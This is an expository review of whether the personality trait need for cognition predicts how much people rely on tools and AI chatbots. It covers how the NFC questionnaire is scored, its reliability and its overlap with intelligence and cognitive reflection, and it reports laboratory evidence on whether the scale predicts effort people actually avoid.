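# Need for cognition as a predictor of reliance on technology and cognitive offloading

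## The trait, the tools and the prediction that links them

Need for cognition (NFC) is a personality trait, the tendency to enjoy effortful thinking and seek it out. Psychologists measure it with a questionnaire in which people rate how much they like or dislike mental work. Since the 1980s, researchers have used the scores mostly to study persuasion, judgment and school performance. More recently, they have used them to study phones, decision aids and chatbots, because one common account holds that people hand work to these tools largely to avoid thinking. If so, the people who enjoy thinking least should hand over the most.

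### From a need for order to the enjoyment of thinking

In 1955, before "need for cognition" named the current trait, the psychologists Arthur Cohen, Ezra Stotland and Donald Wolfe used the phrase to mean a need to structure situations in meaningful, integrated ways and so make the world understandable. They thought of it as a drive. A person whose need went unmet would feel "tension and deprivation" and would try to put the situation in order.

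John Cacioppo and Richard Petty gave the term its present sense in *The need for cognition* (1982). According to *A Theoretical Framework for the Development of Need for Cognition* (Aerts, Lavrijsen and colleagues, 2024), they dropped the drive model and asked how rewarding different people find mental activity in itself. They defined the trait as the tendency to "engage in and enjoy thinking". By "need" they meant only a likelihood or tendency, not a lack that has to be filled.

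Cohen's need for cognition and the modern trait can predict opposite responses to technology. Cohen's version is close to what psychologists now call need for closure, the desire for a definite answer and dislike of ambiguity. In studies that used Cohen's measures, high scorers wanted things settled even if that meant relying on a rule of thumb or an expert's word. Such a person might well like a machine that supplies a firm answer, whereas someone high in the modern trait should, if anything, prefer to work the answer out. Some authors also abbreviate need for closure as NFC, so the abbreviation alone does not show which scale a study used.

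Cacioppo and Petty reported four studies. In the first, they gave a pool of questions to university faculty, whom they expected to like thinking, and to assembly-line workers, whom they expected to like it less. They used the answers to choose the questions for their scale. In the fourth, they asked people about a simple and a complex version of the same mental task. A difference in attitudes to the two versions appeared only when the researchers took account of each person's score on the scale.

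The trait concerns motivation rather than ability, although scores correlated positively with general intelligence in the third study. According to Daniel Lassiter's encyclopedia entry *Need for Cognition*, low scorers can think as much and as well as high scorers when a situation strongly calls for hard thinking, and high scorers may not think hard when a situation requires very little thought. The trait should therefore show most when people are free to choose how hard to think, as they usually are when deciding whether to use a tool.

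Need for cognition (NFC) is somewhat stable, though less so than the word "trait" may suggest. Aerts and colleagues found only four studies that had followed people's NFC over time. In one, which tracked students through the last years of school, scores at different times correlated at 0.59, so students roughly kept their rank, though many moved up or down. In another, which covered ages 16 to 95, average scores rose among the youngest adults and fell slightly among everyone older.

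### The cognitive miser and dual-process theory

The idea that people think as little as they can get away with has a separate origin. Susan Fiske and Shelley Taylor popularized the phrase "cognitive miser" in their 1984 textbook *Social Cognition*. They argued that people face far more information than they can process, so they use stereotypes, first impressions and rules of thumb where a full analysis would take too much effort. Fiske and Taylor applied this to everyone, and treated it as a reasonable response to limited capacity as much as a failing. The book's second edition, in 1991, replaced this image with the "motivated tactician", who chooses among several ways of thinking according to goals and circumstances.

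Research on persuasion was moving the same way. Chaiken and Ledgerwood (2015) recall that theorists around 1980 were asking whether people change their minds only by scrutinizing arguments or sometimes do it with less effort. Chaiken's heuristic-systematic model and Petty and Cacioppo's elaboration likelihood model allowed for either. Briñol and Petty, in *Individual Differences in Attitude Change*, describe the elaboration likelihood model as a continuum from almost no thought about a message to extensive thought. Toward the low end, people go by simple cues, such as whether the speaker seems to be an expert, and toward the high end they weigh the arguments. NFC entered these models as one reason people differ in how much they think about a message. High scorers tend to judge a message by the quality of its arguments, while low scorers rely more on who is speaking.

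Dual-process theory extends the contrast to reasoning and judgment as a whole. Intuition is fast and takes little effort, while deliberation is slow and effortful and can be used to check or replace intuitive answers. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, people usually think of "two" at once. Noticing that it was Noah who built the ark takes deliberation, and many people who know the story well miss the error.

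If deliberation takes effort, people will often skip it and accept their intuitive answer, even when they have the knowledge and ability to correct it. Theorists of reasoning call this cognitive miserliness, the tendency to avoid effortful thinking when an easier way to reach an answer is available.

Low NFC is not the same as strong trust in intuition. Seymour Epstein, whose theory of personality has a rational and an experiential system, measured the rational system with a modified NFC scale and the experiential system with a scale called Faith in Intuition. Scores on the two scales were uncorrelated, so a person can enjoy hard thinking and also trust hunches.

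Fiske and Taylor used "cognitive misers" for people in general, but the term has since narrowed. Fleischhauer, Schweitzer and Enge (2024), in *Yes, I Can*, use it for people with low NFC and call people with high NFC "chronic cognizers". The argument about technology needs both meanings, the general one to explain why anybody hands thinking to a tool and the narrower one to explain why some people do it more.

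### Cognitive offloading

The standard definition of cognitive offloading comes from Evan Risko and Sam Gilbert's *Cognitive Offloading* (2016), which describes it as the use of physical action to change a task so that it demands less of the mind. Their examples are tilting one's head to look at a rotated picture instead of rotating it mentally, and setting a phone reminder for an appointment. *Offloading items from memory* adds writing a grocery list and using a calculator to work out a restaurant tip. Offloading does not require a device, so leaving a parcel by the front door as a reminder also counts.

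People also offload cognitive work onto each other. Armitage and Redshaw (2024), in *Can you help me?*, point out that people relied on each other for reminders, ideas and skills they lacked long before they had computers, and still do. A chatbot is somewhere between a calculator and a helpful colleague. The physical action is typing a question, and the work offloaded can be almost anything from arithmetic to drafting a letter.

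Risko and Gilbert's definition covers what the action does to the task, but not why the person takes it. Someone may write a list out of laziness, because the list is too long to remember, or because forgetting an item would cause problems. Armitage and Redshaw had to deal with this when they designed an experiment around a memory game in which participants could ask a virtual helper for the answers. Participants who could ask for help immediately might do so merely to avoid effort, so the researchers kept each player's score on the screen and offered cash prizes.

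The miserliness account holds that people use technology largely to avoid effortful thinking. Nathaniel Barr and colleagues made a similar argument about smartphones in 2015, and others have since extended it to AI.

### Uptake, acceptance and overreliance

"Reliance" covers several things a person can do with a tool, and a trait might predict one but not another. Suppose Maria bought a jacket on 14 March from a shop that takes returns for 45 days, and it is now 2 May. She could count the days on a calendar, but she asks a chatbot whether she can still return it. This is *uptake*, which means consulting or using an aid when one could do without it.

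The chatbot replies that 44 days have passed and that Maria is still in time. Her second decision is whether to accept this answer. If she takes it as it stands and sets off for the shop, that is *acceptance*, which means adopting an aid's output after seeing it. But the reply is wrong. There are 31 days from 14 March to 14 April and another 18 to 2 May, for a total of 49. Her acceptance would therefore also be *overreliance*, which means accepting an aid's output when it is wrong. If the chatbot had given the right number and Maria had rejected it, that would have been *underreliance*.

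*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) traces the last of these distinctions to Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley, who in 1997 separated the misuse of automation (too much reliance) from its disuse (too little). *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) defines overreliance more widely. It also counts handing a decision to an AI system when doing so is inappropriate, which includes part of what happens at the uptake stage. The narrower definition is more useful for testing a trait because it separates Maria's choice to ask from her failure to check.

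The two stages also differ in how deliberate they are. Maria knows she is asking a chatbot, but not that she is accepting an error. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes overreliance as typically unintentional, and as a behavior distinct from the trust a person may feel.

Studies differ in which stage they measure. Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The efficiency-gain illusion*, gave people short tasks and defined AI use as prompting a chatbot, which is a measure of uptake. In many experiments with decision aids, the advice appears on everyone's screen, so researchers can observe only acceptance. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026) measures how willing people say they are to rely on a system for later tasks, which is an intention they may not act on.

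Even acceptance and overreliance can come apart in the numbers. Suppose an aid gives 100 pieces of advice, of which 80 are right and 20 wrong:

| | Right advice accepted (of 80) | Wrong advice accepted (of 20) | Acceptance rate | Overreliance rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 80 | 0 | 80% | 0% |
| Ben | 64 | 16 | 80% | 80% |
| Carl | 80 | 20 | 100% | 100% |

Ana and Ben have the same acceptance rate, but Ana catches every error and Ben catches one in five. Ben would pass two of the checks for excessive reliance that *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* lists, since he accepts advice no more often than the aid is right, and accepts wrong advice no more often than right advice. Carl checks nothing and still gets 80 answers right, which may be better than he would do alone. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) points out that agreeing with everything an accurate system says can produce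 good results but is only compliance. A study that reports how often people followed the advice, without separating right advice from wrong, would show no difference between Ana and Ben.

### The prediction

With these terms in place, the argument that links the trait to the tools is short:

1. People avoid mental effort when they can.
2. Tools save mental effort.
3. People differ in how much they dislike mental effort.
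4. The NFC scale measures that difference.

So people with low NFC should rely on tools more than people with high NFC.

A simple inequality shows how the links fit together. Yu and colleagues start from the idea that people should delegate a task when doing it themselves costs more than using the tool. Let *u* be the mental effort a task takes unaided and *a* the effort it takes with the tool. Let *k* be how much a particular person minds each unit of effort, and let *c* be the tool's other costs, such as time and money, minus its other benefits, such as a better answer. The person uses the tool when

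*k*(*u* − *a*) > *c*

The first link makes *k* positive for most people, and the second makes *u* larger than *a*. Under the third, *k* varies from person to person, and under the fourth, a low NFC score indicates a high *k*. If all four hold, the left side of the inequality should exceed the right on more tasks for people with lower NFC. If a tool saves no effort on some task, *u* − *a* is zero, *k* drops out, and high and low scorers should behave alike.

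The same reasoning applies to accepting an answer. Once Maria has her reply, she can avoid the work of checking it. Someone who minds effort more should check less and so accept more wrong answers. Persuasion research suggests the same, because low scorers in those studies rely more on a source's apparent expertise, and a fluent chatbot can easily seem expert. The account therefore makes two predictions, one about who asks and one about who believes a wrong answer, and evidence for one would not establish the other.

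Each of the four links is an empirical claim that could be false even if the others are true, so each needs its own examination. It makes sense to start with the fourth, because researchers already assume it when they include the scale in a study of technology. For example, *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (2026), by Yu and colleagues, uses the scale to measure people's willingness to think. Whether the scale does measure this depends on what its questions ask and how people answer them.

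## What the questionnaire measures

### The statements and the scoring

People completing the NFC scale rate how well each statement on a list describes them. One statement is "Thinking is not my idea of fun", and another is about liking complicated problems more than easy ones. Ratings usually run from 1 ("extremely uncharacteristic of me") to 5 ("extremely characteristic of me"). The statements have no right answers, and respondents don't solve any problems.

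Cacioppo and Petty wrote 45 statements and kept the 34 that best separated the university faculty from the assembly-line workers. In 1984, with a third author, they cut the list to 18, and most later research has used that version. Lins de Holanda Coelho, Hanel and Wolf (2018) report in *The Very Efficient Assessment of Need for Cognition* that scores on the 34-item and 18-item versions correlated at 0.95, where 1 is a perfect correlation. They also gave the 18 statements to 821 Americans and 476 Britons and made a shorter version from the six that best separated high scorers from low scorers in both countries. People took an average of 43 seconds to answer the six-item version and 115 seconds to answer the 18-item version.

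Some statements express a dislike of thinking, so researchers reverse the ratings by subtracting them from 6. Suppose Tom fills in the six-item form:

| Statement (shortened) | Tom's rating | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Prefers complex to simple problems | 4 | 4 |
| Likes being responsible for situations that need a lot of thinking | 3 | 3 |
| Thinking is not his idea of fun (reversed) | 2 | 4 |
| Would rather do something that needs little thought (reversed) | 3 | 3 |
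| Enjoys finding new solutions to problems | 5 | 5 |
| Prefers a difficult, important task to an easier, less important one | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **22** |

Tom's total is 22 out of 30. Some researchers report the total and others, including Yu and colleagues, report the average, which for Tom is 3.67.

The reversed statements are there partly to catch people who agree with everything. Nine of the 18 statements on the longer form are reversed, so someone who ticks 5 for every statement gets 54 points, exactly the middle of the range. The six-item form has only two reversed statements, so the same person would get 22 points, as many as Tom.

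The six-item form also omits two statements from the 18-item form that bear closely on the miserliness account. One, "I only think as hard as I have to," nearly defines cognitive miserliness, and the other is about liking tasks that need little thought once learned. Neither separated high from low scorers sharply enough to be kept. The short form is therefore more about liking a challenge than avoiding effort, although the two are closely related. *Twin-2K-500* (2025), a dataset of over 2,000 people's answers to more than 500 questions, includes the 18-item form.

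### Reliability, stability and structure

Researchers usually report a scale's reliability as Cronbach's alpha, which is high when people who agree with one statement also tend to agree with the others. For *k* statements whose average correlation with each other is *r*, alpha is approximately

α = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

Alpha rises if a scale has more statements or if the statements are more alike. Lins de Holanda Coelho and colleagues found an alpha of 0.94 for the 18-item form in their American sample and 0.91 in their British one, compared with 0.90 and 0.86 for the six-item form. Dropping two thirds of the statements lowered alpha only slightly because the remaining six correlated more strongly with each other (0.60 on average among the Americans) than the 12 dropped statements did (0.41). Alpha has been lower in other samples. *Need for cognition, academic self-efficacy and parental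 education*, a German study, used the same six statements and found an alpha of 0.76.

Alpha is a poor guide to whether a scale covers the whole trait. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026), a study of how people take advice from AI, three NFC items had an alpha of 0.88. By the formula above, this implies an average correlation of about 0.71, so participants answered the three almost as if they were one question. *Science vs. Conspiracy Theory about COVID-19* found an alpha of only 0.42 for the German four-item version, but when that version's developers gave it to the same people twice, the two sets of scores correlated at 0.78. Its four statements seem to cover different parts of the trait, and people answer them fairly consistently over time.

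Longer versions give more consistent scores when people take them twice. *Creative Mathematical Reasoning* reports a correlation of 0.88 between the two sets of scores for a 30-item Swedish version, and *Teachers’ Educational Beliefs and Need for Cognition* reports 0.89 for the Turkish 18-item version. Both are well above the 0.59 that Aerts and colleagues cite for students over the last years of school. The questionnaire probably doesn't cause most of that gap, since teenagers' liking for mental work may really change over several years.

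Most studies find that a single factor, running from low to high, accounts for most of what the statements have in common, though a few have found two or three factors. In the samples of Lins de Holanda Coelho and colleagues, the single factor accounted for 48% of the variation in Americans' answers and 37% in Britons'. The rest comes from what is peculiar to each statement and from noise. Researchers who adapted the scale in Australia, Germany and Greece, and for Hispanic Americans, dropped one or more statements that fitted poorly, but none of the six on the short form.

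### Intelligence, openness and a near twin

The best evidence on how NFC relates to intelligence is a meta-analysis by Schweitzer, Lindenberg and colleagues (2025), *The Relationship of Need for Cognition and Typical Intellectual Engagement with Intelligence*. Across the studies it combined, NFC correlated at 0.19 with fluid intelligence, the ability to reason through new problems, and at 0.24 with crystallized intelligence, the knowledge a person has built up. Individual studies varied a good deal, and some found almost no correlation.

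A correlation of 0.19 is small. If both scores follow a bell curve, about 56 out of 100 people in the top half for NFC will also be in the top half for fluid intelligence, compared with 50 if the two were unrelated.

NFC and fluid intelligence may each increase the other. In *Crystallized Intelligence, Fluid Intelligence, and Need for Cognition*, Scherrer, Breit and Preckel (2024) tested 341 German pupils twice, a year apart. Pupils who began higher in either trait gained more in the other. Schweitzer and colleagues describe the results of other such studies as mixed, and nearly all of those studies also come from German schools.

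The meta-analysis also covers typical intellectual engagement, a trait that other psychologists proposed in 1992 to describe how drawn people are to intellectually demanding activities. Its questionnaire correlates with the NFC scale at between 0.78 and 0.87, about as highly as two versions of the same scale might. Typical intellectual engagement is more closely linked to knowledge (0.35) than to fluid intelligence (0.12), possibly because its questionnaire includes statements about reading. Apart from those statements, it is hard to say what one questionnaire measures that the other does not.

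Openness to experience, the "Big Five" personality trait that covers curiosity, imagination and interest in new things, overlaps less with NFC. Lins de Holanda Coelho and colleagues found a correlation of 0.45 among 299 Britons who took the six-item form, and an earlier study with the 18-item form found 0.37. The two traits therefore share between 14% and 20% of their variation, which is the square of the correlation.

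These overlaps matter for research on technology because a link between NFC and the use of some tool could reflect intelligence or openness instead. *What Is Mathematical Giftedness?* found, in a sample of about 100 people, that NFC explained only an additional 0.4% of the variation in mathematical ability beyond age, gender, fluid intelligence and openness, and this addition was not statistically significant. The result may not apply to tool use, and 100 people is a small sample for detecting a small effect.

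### The Cognitive Reflection Test

The Cognitive Reflection Test (CRT) is a set of short problems, each with a tempting wrong answer. Shane Frederick introduced it in 2005 with three problems. In *Cognitive reflection is a distinct and measurable trait* (2024), Meyer, Attali and colleagues used a longer version that included this problem: a drill and a hammer cost $330 in total, and the drill costs $300 more than the hammer, so how much does the hammer cost? Two thirds of participants answered $30, but then the drill alone would cost $330. The right answer is $15, which 26% gave.

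Frederick, who also co-wrote the 2024 paper, had proposed the test as a behavioral measure of need for cognition. It gives people a reason to stop and think and records whether they do, while the questionnaire asks whether they like to. If the two measured the same thing, their scores should agree closely, but Lins de Holanda Coelho and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.26, and earlier studies had found between 0.22 and 0.28. That is only slightly higher than the correlation between need for cognition and intelligence.

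Part of the reason is that the CRT also requires mathematics. Among the 4,407 participants in a study by Meyer and colleagues, CRT scores correlated at 0.75 with scores on a test of ordinary mathematics questions. The researchers had disagreed about whether the CRT was anything more than a mathematics test, and they designed the study together to find out. The CRT was better than the mathematics test at predicting how people did on trick questions that needed little or no mathematics. So it does measure a tendency to reflect, along with a good deal of mathematical skill.

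The same study gives a rough idea of how many errors came from not checking and how many from lacking the skill. After the first attempt, the researchers told participants which problems they had got wrong and let them try again. The average score rose from 2.7 out of 8 to 3.9, so some of the errors came from people who could have found the answer but had not stopped to check. But even when they knew which answers were wrong, people still missed about half of the problems on average, probably in many cases because they lacked the skill.

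### Enjoying thinking and being good at it

Schweitzer and colleagues suggest that one reason NFC correlates only weakly with intelligence test scores is that NFC describes what people typically like to do, while the tests measure the best they can do when they try. They also point out that many reasoning tests have time limits, which leave little room for the slow, thorough work that people high in NFC are supposed to enjoy.

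Someone who enjoys thinking may still do it badly, for several reasons. They may lack the knowledge or mathematics a problem requires. They may not notice a problem, like people who answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark (it was Noah). Or they may think hard in the wrong direction. In a common memory experiment, people study a list of related words, such as "table" and "legs", and later try to recognize which words were on it. High scorers are more likely to "remember" a related word that wasn't listed, such as "chair", apparently because they thought more about what the listed words had in common.

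The opposite case is just as common. An accountant may find arithmetic tedious but almost never get it wrong, because she is good at it and has years of practice. She might well use a calculator for everything, yet still be the person most likely to notice a wrong total.

People's choice to use a tool may depend on what they enjoy, but catching its mistakes also depends on skill. *When Cognitive Reflection Leads to Less Overall but More Systematic Judgment Bias* compared several measures as predictors of people's average error in a judgment task. Scores on need for cognition (NFC) and the Cognitive Reflection Test (CRT) correlated with each other, but only the CRT scores predicted the error.

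### What the ratings leave out

Tom's 22 points reflect how he describes himself in general, not how hard he will work on any particular task. Even general habits are only loosely related to the ratings. *Investment Trait, Activity Engagement, and Age* found a correlation of 0.25 between NFC and how often people reported doing intellectual activities. The activity list had an alpha of only 0.58, so the real relation may be stronger.

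People may also score higher because they want to look thoughtful. Lins de Holanda Coelho and colleagues gave 221 of their American participants a social desirability scale, which measures how far people describe themselves in flattering terms. It correlated at 0.22 with the six-item form and 0.23 with the 18-item form. These correlations are small, but NFC's correlation with fluid intelligence is about the same size.

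Other figures from the same study fit this explanation. The average points for the six statements add up to 22.1 for the Americans and 21.4 for the Britons, well above the neutral score of 18. In both countries, people most firmly rejected the statement that thinking is not their idea of fun, which is perhaps the least flattering one to agree with. But people who sign up for online surveys may like thinking more than most, so these figures are not strong evidence of exaggeration.

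Exaggeration distorts a correlation when some people exaggerate more than others, since correlations depend only on how people compare with each other. In a survey about chatbots, a person who wants to seem thoughtful may overstate how much she enjoys thinking and understate how often she has a chatbot do it for her. Enough people like her would produce the negative correlation that the miserliness account predicts, even if NFC had nothing to do with chatbot use. Studies that record behavior rather than ask about it avoid this particular problem.

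### The cost of short forms and median splits

AI studies have used versions of the scale that vary widely in length. *Understanding Critical Thinking in Generative Artificial Intelligence Use* (2025) used all 18 items. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) used four items from the six-item form, and *To Trust or to Think* (2021) used the four with the highest factor loadings (those most closely tied to the common dimension). *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* used three.

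A three-item version measures need for cognition less precisely than the longer forms. If the average correlation between statements is 0.50, as in the British sample, the formula for alpha gives 0.86 for six items and 0.75 for three. Three items also allow only 13 possible totals, compared with 73 on the 18-item form, so many people get the same score. As a result, correlations with behavior will tend to be smaller.

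Choosing the statements that are most alike also narrows the trait being measured. In *The role of the need for cognition*, Juric describes a five-item version made for a survey of students' reading as measuring something narrower than the original concept. Since researchers often pick their own items, two studies that both report "need for cognition" may have measured somewhat different things.

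The choice of questionnaire version has affected results. Lins de Holanda Coelho and colleagues describe a large replication project that used a six-item version, different from the one they later validated, and failed to find the classic result that strong arguments make more difference to people high in NFC. Critics pointed to that version's low reliability and found the effect with the 18-item form. The miserliness account's prediction about who will accept a wrong answer draws on the same persuasion research.

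Shortening the questionnaire does not always weaken its correlations much. A two-item version, written for an American election survey, correlated with openness at 0.36, compared with 0.45 for the six-item form, and with the Cognitive Reflection Test at 0.21, compared with 0.26. A short form will usually detect a strong relation but may miss a weak one.

A second loss comes from the median split, which divides people at the middle score into a "high" and a "low" group. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) does this with totals on the six-item form. Where the line falls depends on who else is in the study. If researchers divided the two samples above at their averages, Tom's 22 points would make him high in NFC among the Britons and low among the Americans. The split can also put people with 23 and 30 points in the same group, and people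 one point apart in different groups.

For scores that follow a bell curve, a split at the median multiplies a correlation by about 0.8, so 0.20 becomes 0.16. *Methodological Considerations in the Recruitment and Analysis of Schizotypy Samples* equates this loss with discarding a third of the data. The loss can be larger when the groups are unequal. Morera, Dane’el and colleagues (2023), in *Discretizing continuous variables in nutrition and obesity research*, compared people's health literacy with how accurately they read food labels. The correlation was 0.30 with the full scores and 0.14 after a split that put 69% of people in the low group.

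Splitting scores into two groups can also make a relation look stronger than it is. *On the Practice of Dichotomization of Quantitative Variables*, by MacCallum, Zhang and colleagues, is the standard critique of splitting. Morera and colleagues report that in the paper's simulations, splitting raised the correlation by chance in over 28% of samples of 300 people when the true correlation was 0.10. Weak relations and samples of a few hundred are common in research on NFC and AI.

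Many of these studies look for an interaction, meaning that some feature of an AI system helps people high in NFC more than people low in it. *Spurious interaction as a result of categorization* warns that dividing a continuous score into categories can produce interactions that do not exist. Testing each group separately can also mislead, because a significant effect in only the high group does not show that the effects differ. The low group's result may have narrowly missed significance. Morera and colleagues recommend a regression that uses everyone's full score, which tests the difference directly and needs no extra data.

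## Whether the scale predicts effort people actually spend

The questionnaire asks people how they feel about mental effort. Using it to predict reliance on technology assumes that low scorers also avoid effort when they can. Researchers can test this without phones or chatbots by offering people easier and harder versions of the same mental task and recording which they choose.

### A choice between two patterns

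Wouter Kool and colleagues introduced a widely used test of this kind, the demand-selection task, in 2010. In each of several hundred rounds, the participant picks one of two patterns on a screen, and a digit then appears in blue or yellow. If the digit is blue, the participant says whether it is higher or lower than 5, and if it is yellow, whether it is odd or even.

The researchers do not tell participants that the patterns differ in how often the digit's color, and with it the rule, changes. With one pattern, the color changes about one time in ten, so someone who keeps picking it might see a blue 7, a blue 3 and a blue 8, and answer "higher, lower, higher". With the other, it changes nine times in ten, so the same digits might call for "higher, odd, higher". Switching rules takes more effort than repeating one, so the share of choices that go to the easier pattern measures how much a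 person avoids effort.

That share is usually about two thirds. It was 65% among more than 800 people in *The transdiagnostic structure of mental effort avoidance* and 66% to 67% in a study by Strobel, Wieder and colleagues (2020), *Dispositional cognitive effort investment and behavioral demand avoidance*. People tend to avoid mental effort, as the miserliness account assumes, but the preference is moderate and depends partly on the instructions. These usually say that people may pick one pattern more often if they come to prefer it. Strobel and colleagues report that in pilot studies with more neutral wording, people did not favor the easier pattern.

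Early results suggested that questionnaires could predict who avoids effort most. In 2013, Kool and colleagues found that people who rated themselves high in self-control chose the easier pattern less often, with a correlation of 0.38 among 50 people. Self-control correlates with NFC at 0.3 to 0.4. In 2018, another group failed to replicate the result with the usual measure, but found the expected relation for both self-control and NFC after accounting for whether each participant had noticed that the patterns differed.

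Strobel and colleagues then ran a larger test, in which 217 adults, most of them students, did two versions of the task in each of two sessions five weeks apart. If low scorers avoid effort more, NFC should correlate negatively with the share of easy choices. The correlations were between −0.05 and 0.06, and none was significant. A second measure, which took account of when each person's choices became consistent, gave the same result. People's choices in the two sessions correlated at 0.61, so people do differ in how much they avoid switching rules, and noise alone doesn't explain why NFC did not predict those differences.

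*Is it cognitive effort you measure?* (Mækelæ, Klevjer and colleagues, 2023) reports six studies that point to the same conclusion. Across the four that used the demand-selection task, the correlation between NFC and choosing the harder pattern was 0.085, which was not significant. The small studies gave unreliable estimates, with correlations of 0.42 among 39 people and −0.19 among 45. The correlation was 0.07 in the largest study, which had about 300 people.

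One likely reason for the null results is that some participants don't realize one pattern is easier than the other. In Strobel and colleagues' data, between 16% and 22% of people settled into a consistent choice only in the second half of a block of trials, and a few never did. Working out which pattern is easier also takes some thought, so some people who choose it may have put effort into finding it. In *The transdiagnostic structure of mental effort avoidance*, people with higher IQs chose the easier pattern more often (a correlation of 0.21), which is hard to explain if easy choices simply reflect a dislike of thinking.

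### Putting a price on effort

In effort discounting, researchers tell people what they are choosing between and measure how much pay they will give up to get the easier task. *What Is the Subjective Cost of Cognitive Effort?* (Westbrook, Kester and Braver, 2013) used the n-back task, in which letters appear one at a time and the participant says whether each matches the letter *n* places earlier. The 1-back requires remembering the previous letter, while the 4-back requires remembering the last four in order and updating them every few seconds.

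Participants practice each level of the n-back task and then choose which they would repeat for money. Suppose the researchers offer Lena $2.00 for the 4-back or $1.00 for the 1-back. The offer for the 1-back goes up if she chooses the 4-back and down if she chooses the 1-back. The first change is 50 cents, and each later change is half the one before.

| Choice | Offer for the 1-back | Offer for the 4-back | Lena takes |
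|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1.00 | $2.00 | 4-back |
| 2 | $1.50 | $2.00 | 1-back |
| 3 | $1.25 | $2.00 | 4-back |
| 4 | $1.38 | $2.00 | 4-back |
| 5 | $1.44 | $2.00 | 1-back |
| 6 | $1.41 | $2.00 | 1-back |
| Final value | $1.39 | | |

Lena is about equally willing to do the 1-back for $1.39 or the 4-back for $2.00, so she will give up 61 cents to avoid the extra effort. In the inequality from the first section, a person takes the easier route when *k*(*u* − *a*) exceeds that route's other drawbacks. The two sides are equal at 61 cents, so that amount is an estimate of *k*(*u* − *a*) in money, with the 4-back as the harder task and the 1-back as the easier one.

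Participants knew that the researchers would pick one of their choices at random and have them repeat the chosen task for the pay they had accepted. That pay depended on keeping up their effort, not on getting the answers right.

On average, the 25 younger adults valued the $2.00 offer for the 4-back at $0.98, and the 25 older adults valued it at $0.40. Across all 50 people, those with higher NFC gave up less money to avoid the harder levels. NFC and the discounting measure shared 10% of their variation, a correlation of about 0.32.

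Later studies mostly found a weaker relation or none. Zerna, Scheffel and colleagues (2023), in *Need for Cognition is associated with a preference for higher task load*, cite one study in which the relation disappeared after correction for task performance and another that found none. The best estimate comes from Mækelæ and colleagues, who used effort discounting in five studies and found an average correlation of 0.17 with NFC, about half the original figure. It remained significant after they controlled for working memory, measured by n-back performance. A poor measure probably doesn't explain the low correlation, since people's discounting was fairly stable when they repeated the task (0.80). Correcting for unreliability in both measures would raise the correlation only to about 0.20.

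The original procedure also has a flaw that matters for this trait. It is based on the assumption that everyone prefers the 1-back, and it never lets anyone choose a harder level for less money, so a person who finds the 1-back boring cannot show it. Zerna and colleagues changed this by first asking 116 people, mostly young women, which of two levels they would prefer for the same pay. Overall, 61% preferred the easiest level and 35% preferred a harder one. When asked what had motivated their choices, 34.5% said they had wanted to avoid effort and 22.4% said they had wanted a challenge.

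The planned test, which split people at the median NFC score and looked only at the first three levels, did not find that high scorers valued the harder levels more. In later, unplanned analyses, low scorers valued the 4-back less than high scorers did (*p* = 0.036), and using everyone's full score gave a similar pattern. This evidence is weak, though. A Bayesian version of the full-score analysis favored no difference between levels in the effect of NFC, and the amounts of money were hypothetical.

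People with low NFC rated the 3-back and 4-back as more demanding than people with high NFC did, and they reported more aversion to the harder levels. NFC predicted these ratings somewhat better than it predicted people's choices. This may be because the questionnaire and the ratings are both self-reports, so the same answering habits affect both.

### When harder thinking pays better

Researchers can also observe effort by testing whether people think harder when there is more to gain. Bolenz, Profitt and colleagues (2022) did this in *Need for cognition does not account for individual differences in metacontrol*, using a game in which players choose between spaceships to collect treasure. The game has two pairs of ships. In each pair, one ship flies to a red planet and the other to a purple planet, and the amount of treasure on each planet drifts over time.

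A player can pick the ship that found a lot of treasure last time. The more accurate strategy, which takes more effort, is to keep track of where each ship goes. If the orange ship has just found a lot of treasure on the red planet, then the green ship, which flies there too, is a good choice even if it found little before. From each player's choices, the researchers estimated a weight between 0 and 1 for how much the player relied on this second strategy. On half of the rounds, they made each piece of treasure worth five points instead of one, and they compared the weights between the two kinds of rounds.

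They expected people with low NFC to respond more to the higher stakes, reasoning that high scorers would think hard anyway. Sandra and Otto had found this pattern in an earlier experiment that required switching between rules, where low scorers worked harder when the reward was higher and high scorers did not.

In both of the new studies, players relied more on the effortful strategy when the stakes were high, but NFC did not predict how much more. In the first study, with 126 people, the correlation was 0.00 in the standard game and 0.12 in a harder version in which ships sometimes swapped destinations. In the second, with 205 people, it was 0.06. The researchers also calculated Bayes factors, which compare how likely the data are under two hypotheses. The factor for the correlation of 0.00 was 0.11, so the data were about nine times as likely if there was no correlation as if there was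 one. The other two factors were 0.28 and 0.24, so those data were about four times as likely if there was no correlation.

These figures are stronger evidence against a large correlation than against a small one. The first study's calculation treated every correlation from −1 to 1 as equally likely in advance, so a true correlation of 0.10 could easily have produced evidence for zero. The researchers got much the same results with other starting assumptions. But they estimated that the larger study could reliably give evidence for a correlation only if the true correlation was at least 0.23.

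The same data can be used to test more directly whether high scorers used the effortful strategy more overall. All six correlations between NFC and the weights were positive, from 0.07 to 0.21, but only the correlation of 0.21, found under high stakes in the second study, had strong evidence behind it. Bolenz and colleagues concluded that NFC does not reliably predict which strategy people use. That is fair for each result alone, but the six results together would also fit a weak positive relation, about as strong as the one for effort discounting.

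### Tests that ask everyone to try their best

Executive functions are the basic mental processes people use to hold back automatic responses, switch between tasks and update what they have in mind. The Stroop test, for example, measures holding back by asking people to name the ink color of the word "red" printed in blue. *No relation of Need for Cognition to basic executive functions* (2021) reports two studies of young adults, one in which 189 people did six tests of holding back and another in which 102 did two tests each of holding back, switching and updating. Neither study found conclusive evidence that NFC was related to any of the measures, and a Bayesian analysis gave moderate evidence that it was not.

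In the broader meta-analysis by Schweitzer and colleagues, NFC did not correlate significantly with holding back (0.04, 2,895 people) or switching (0.01, 1,727 people). Working-memory capacity, the amount a person can hold and process at once, correlated at 0.15 with NFC and typical intellectual engagement combined.

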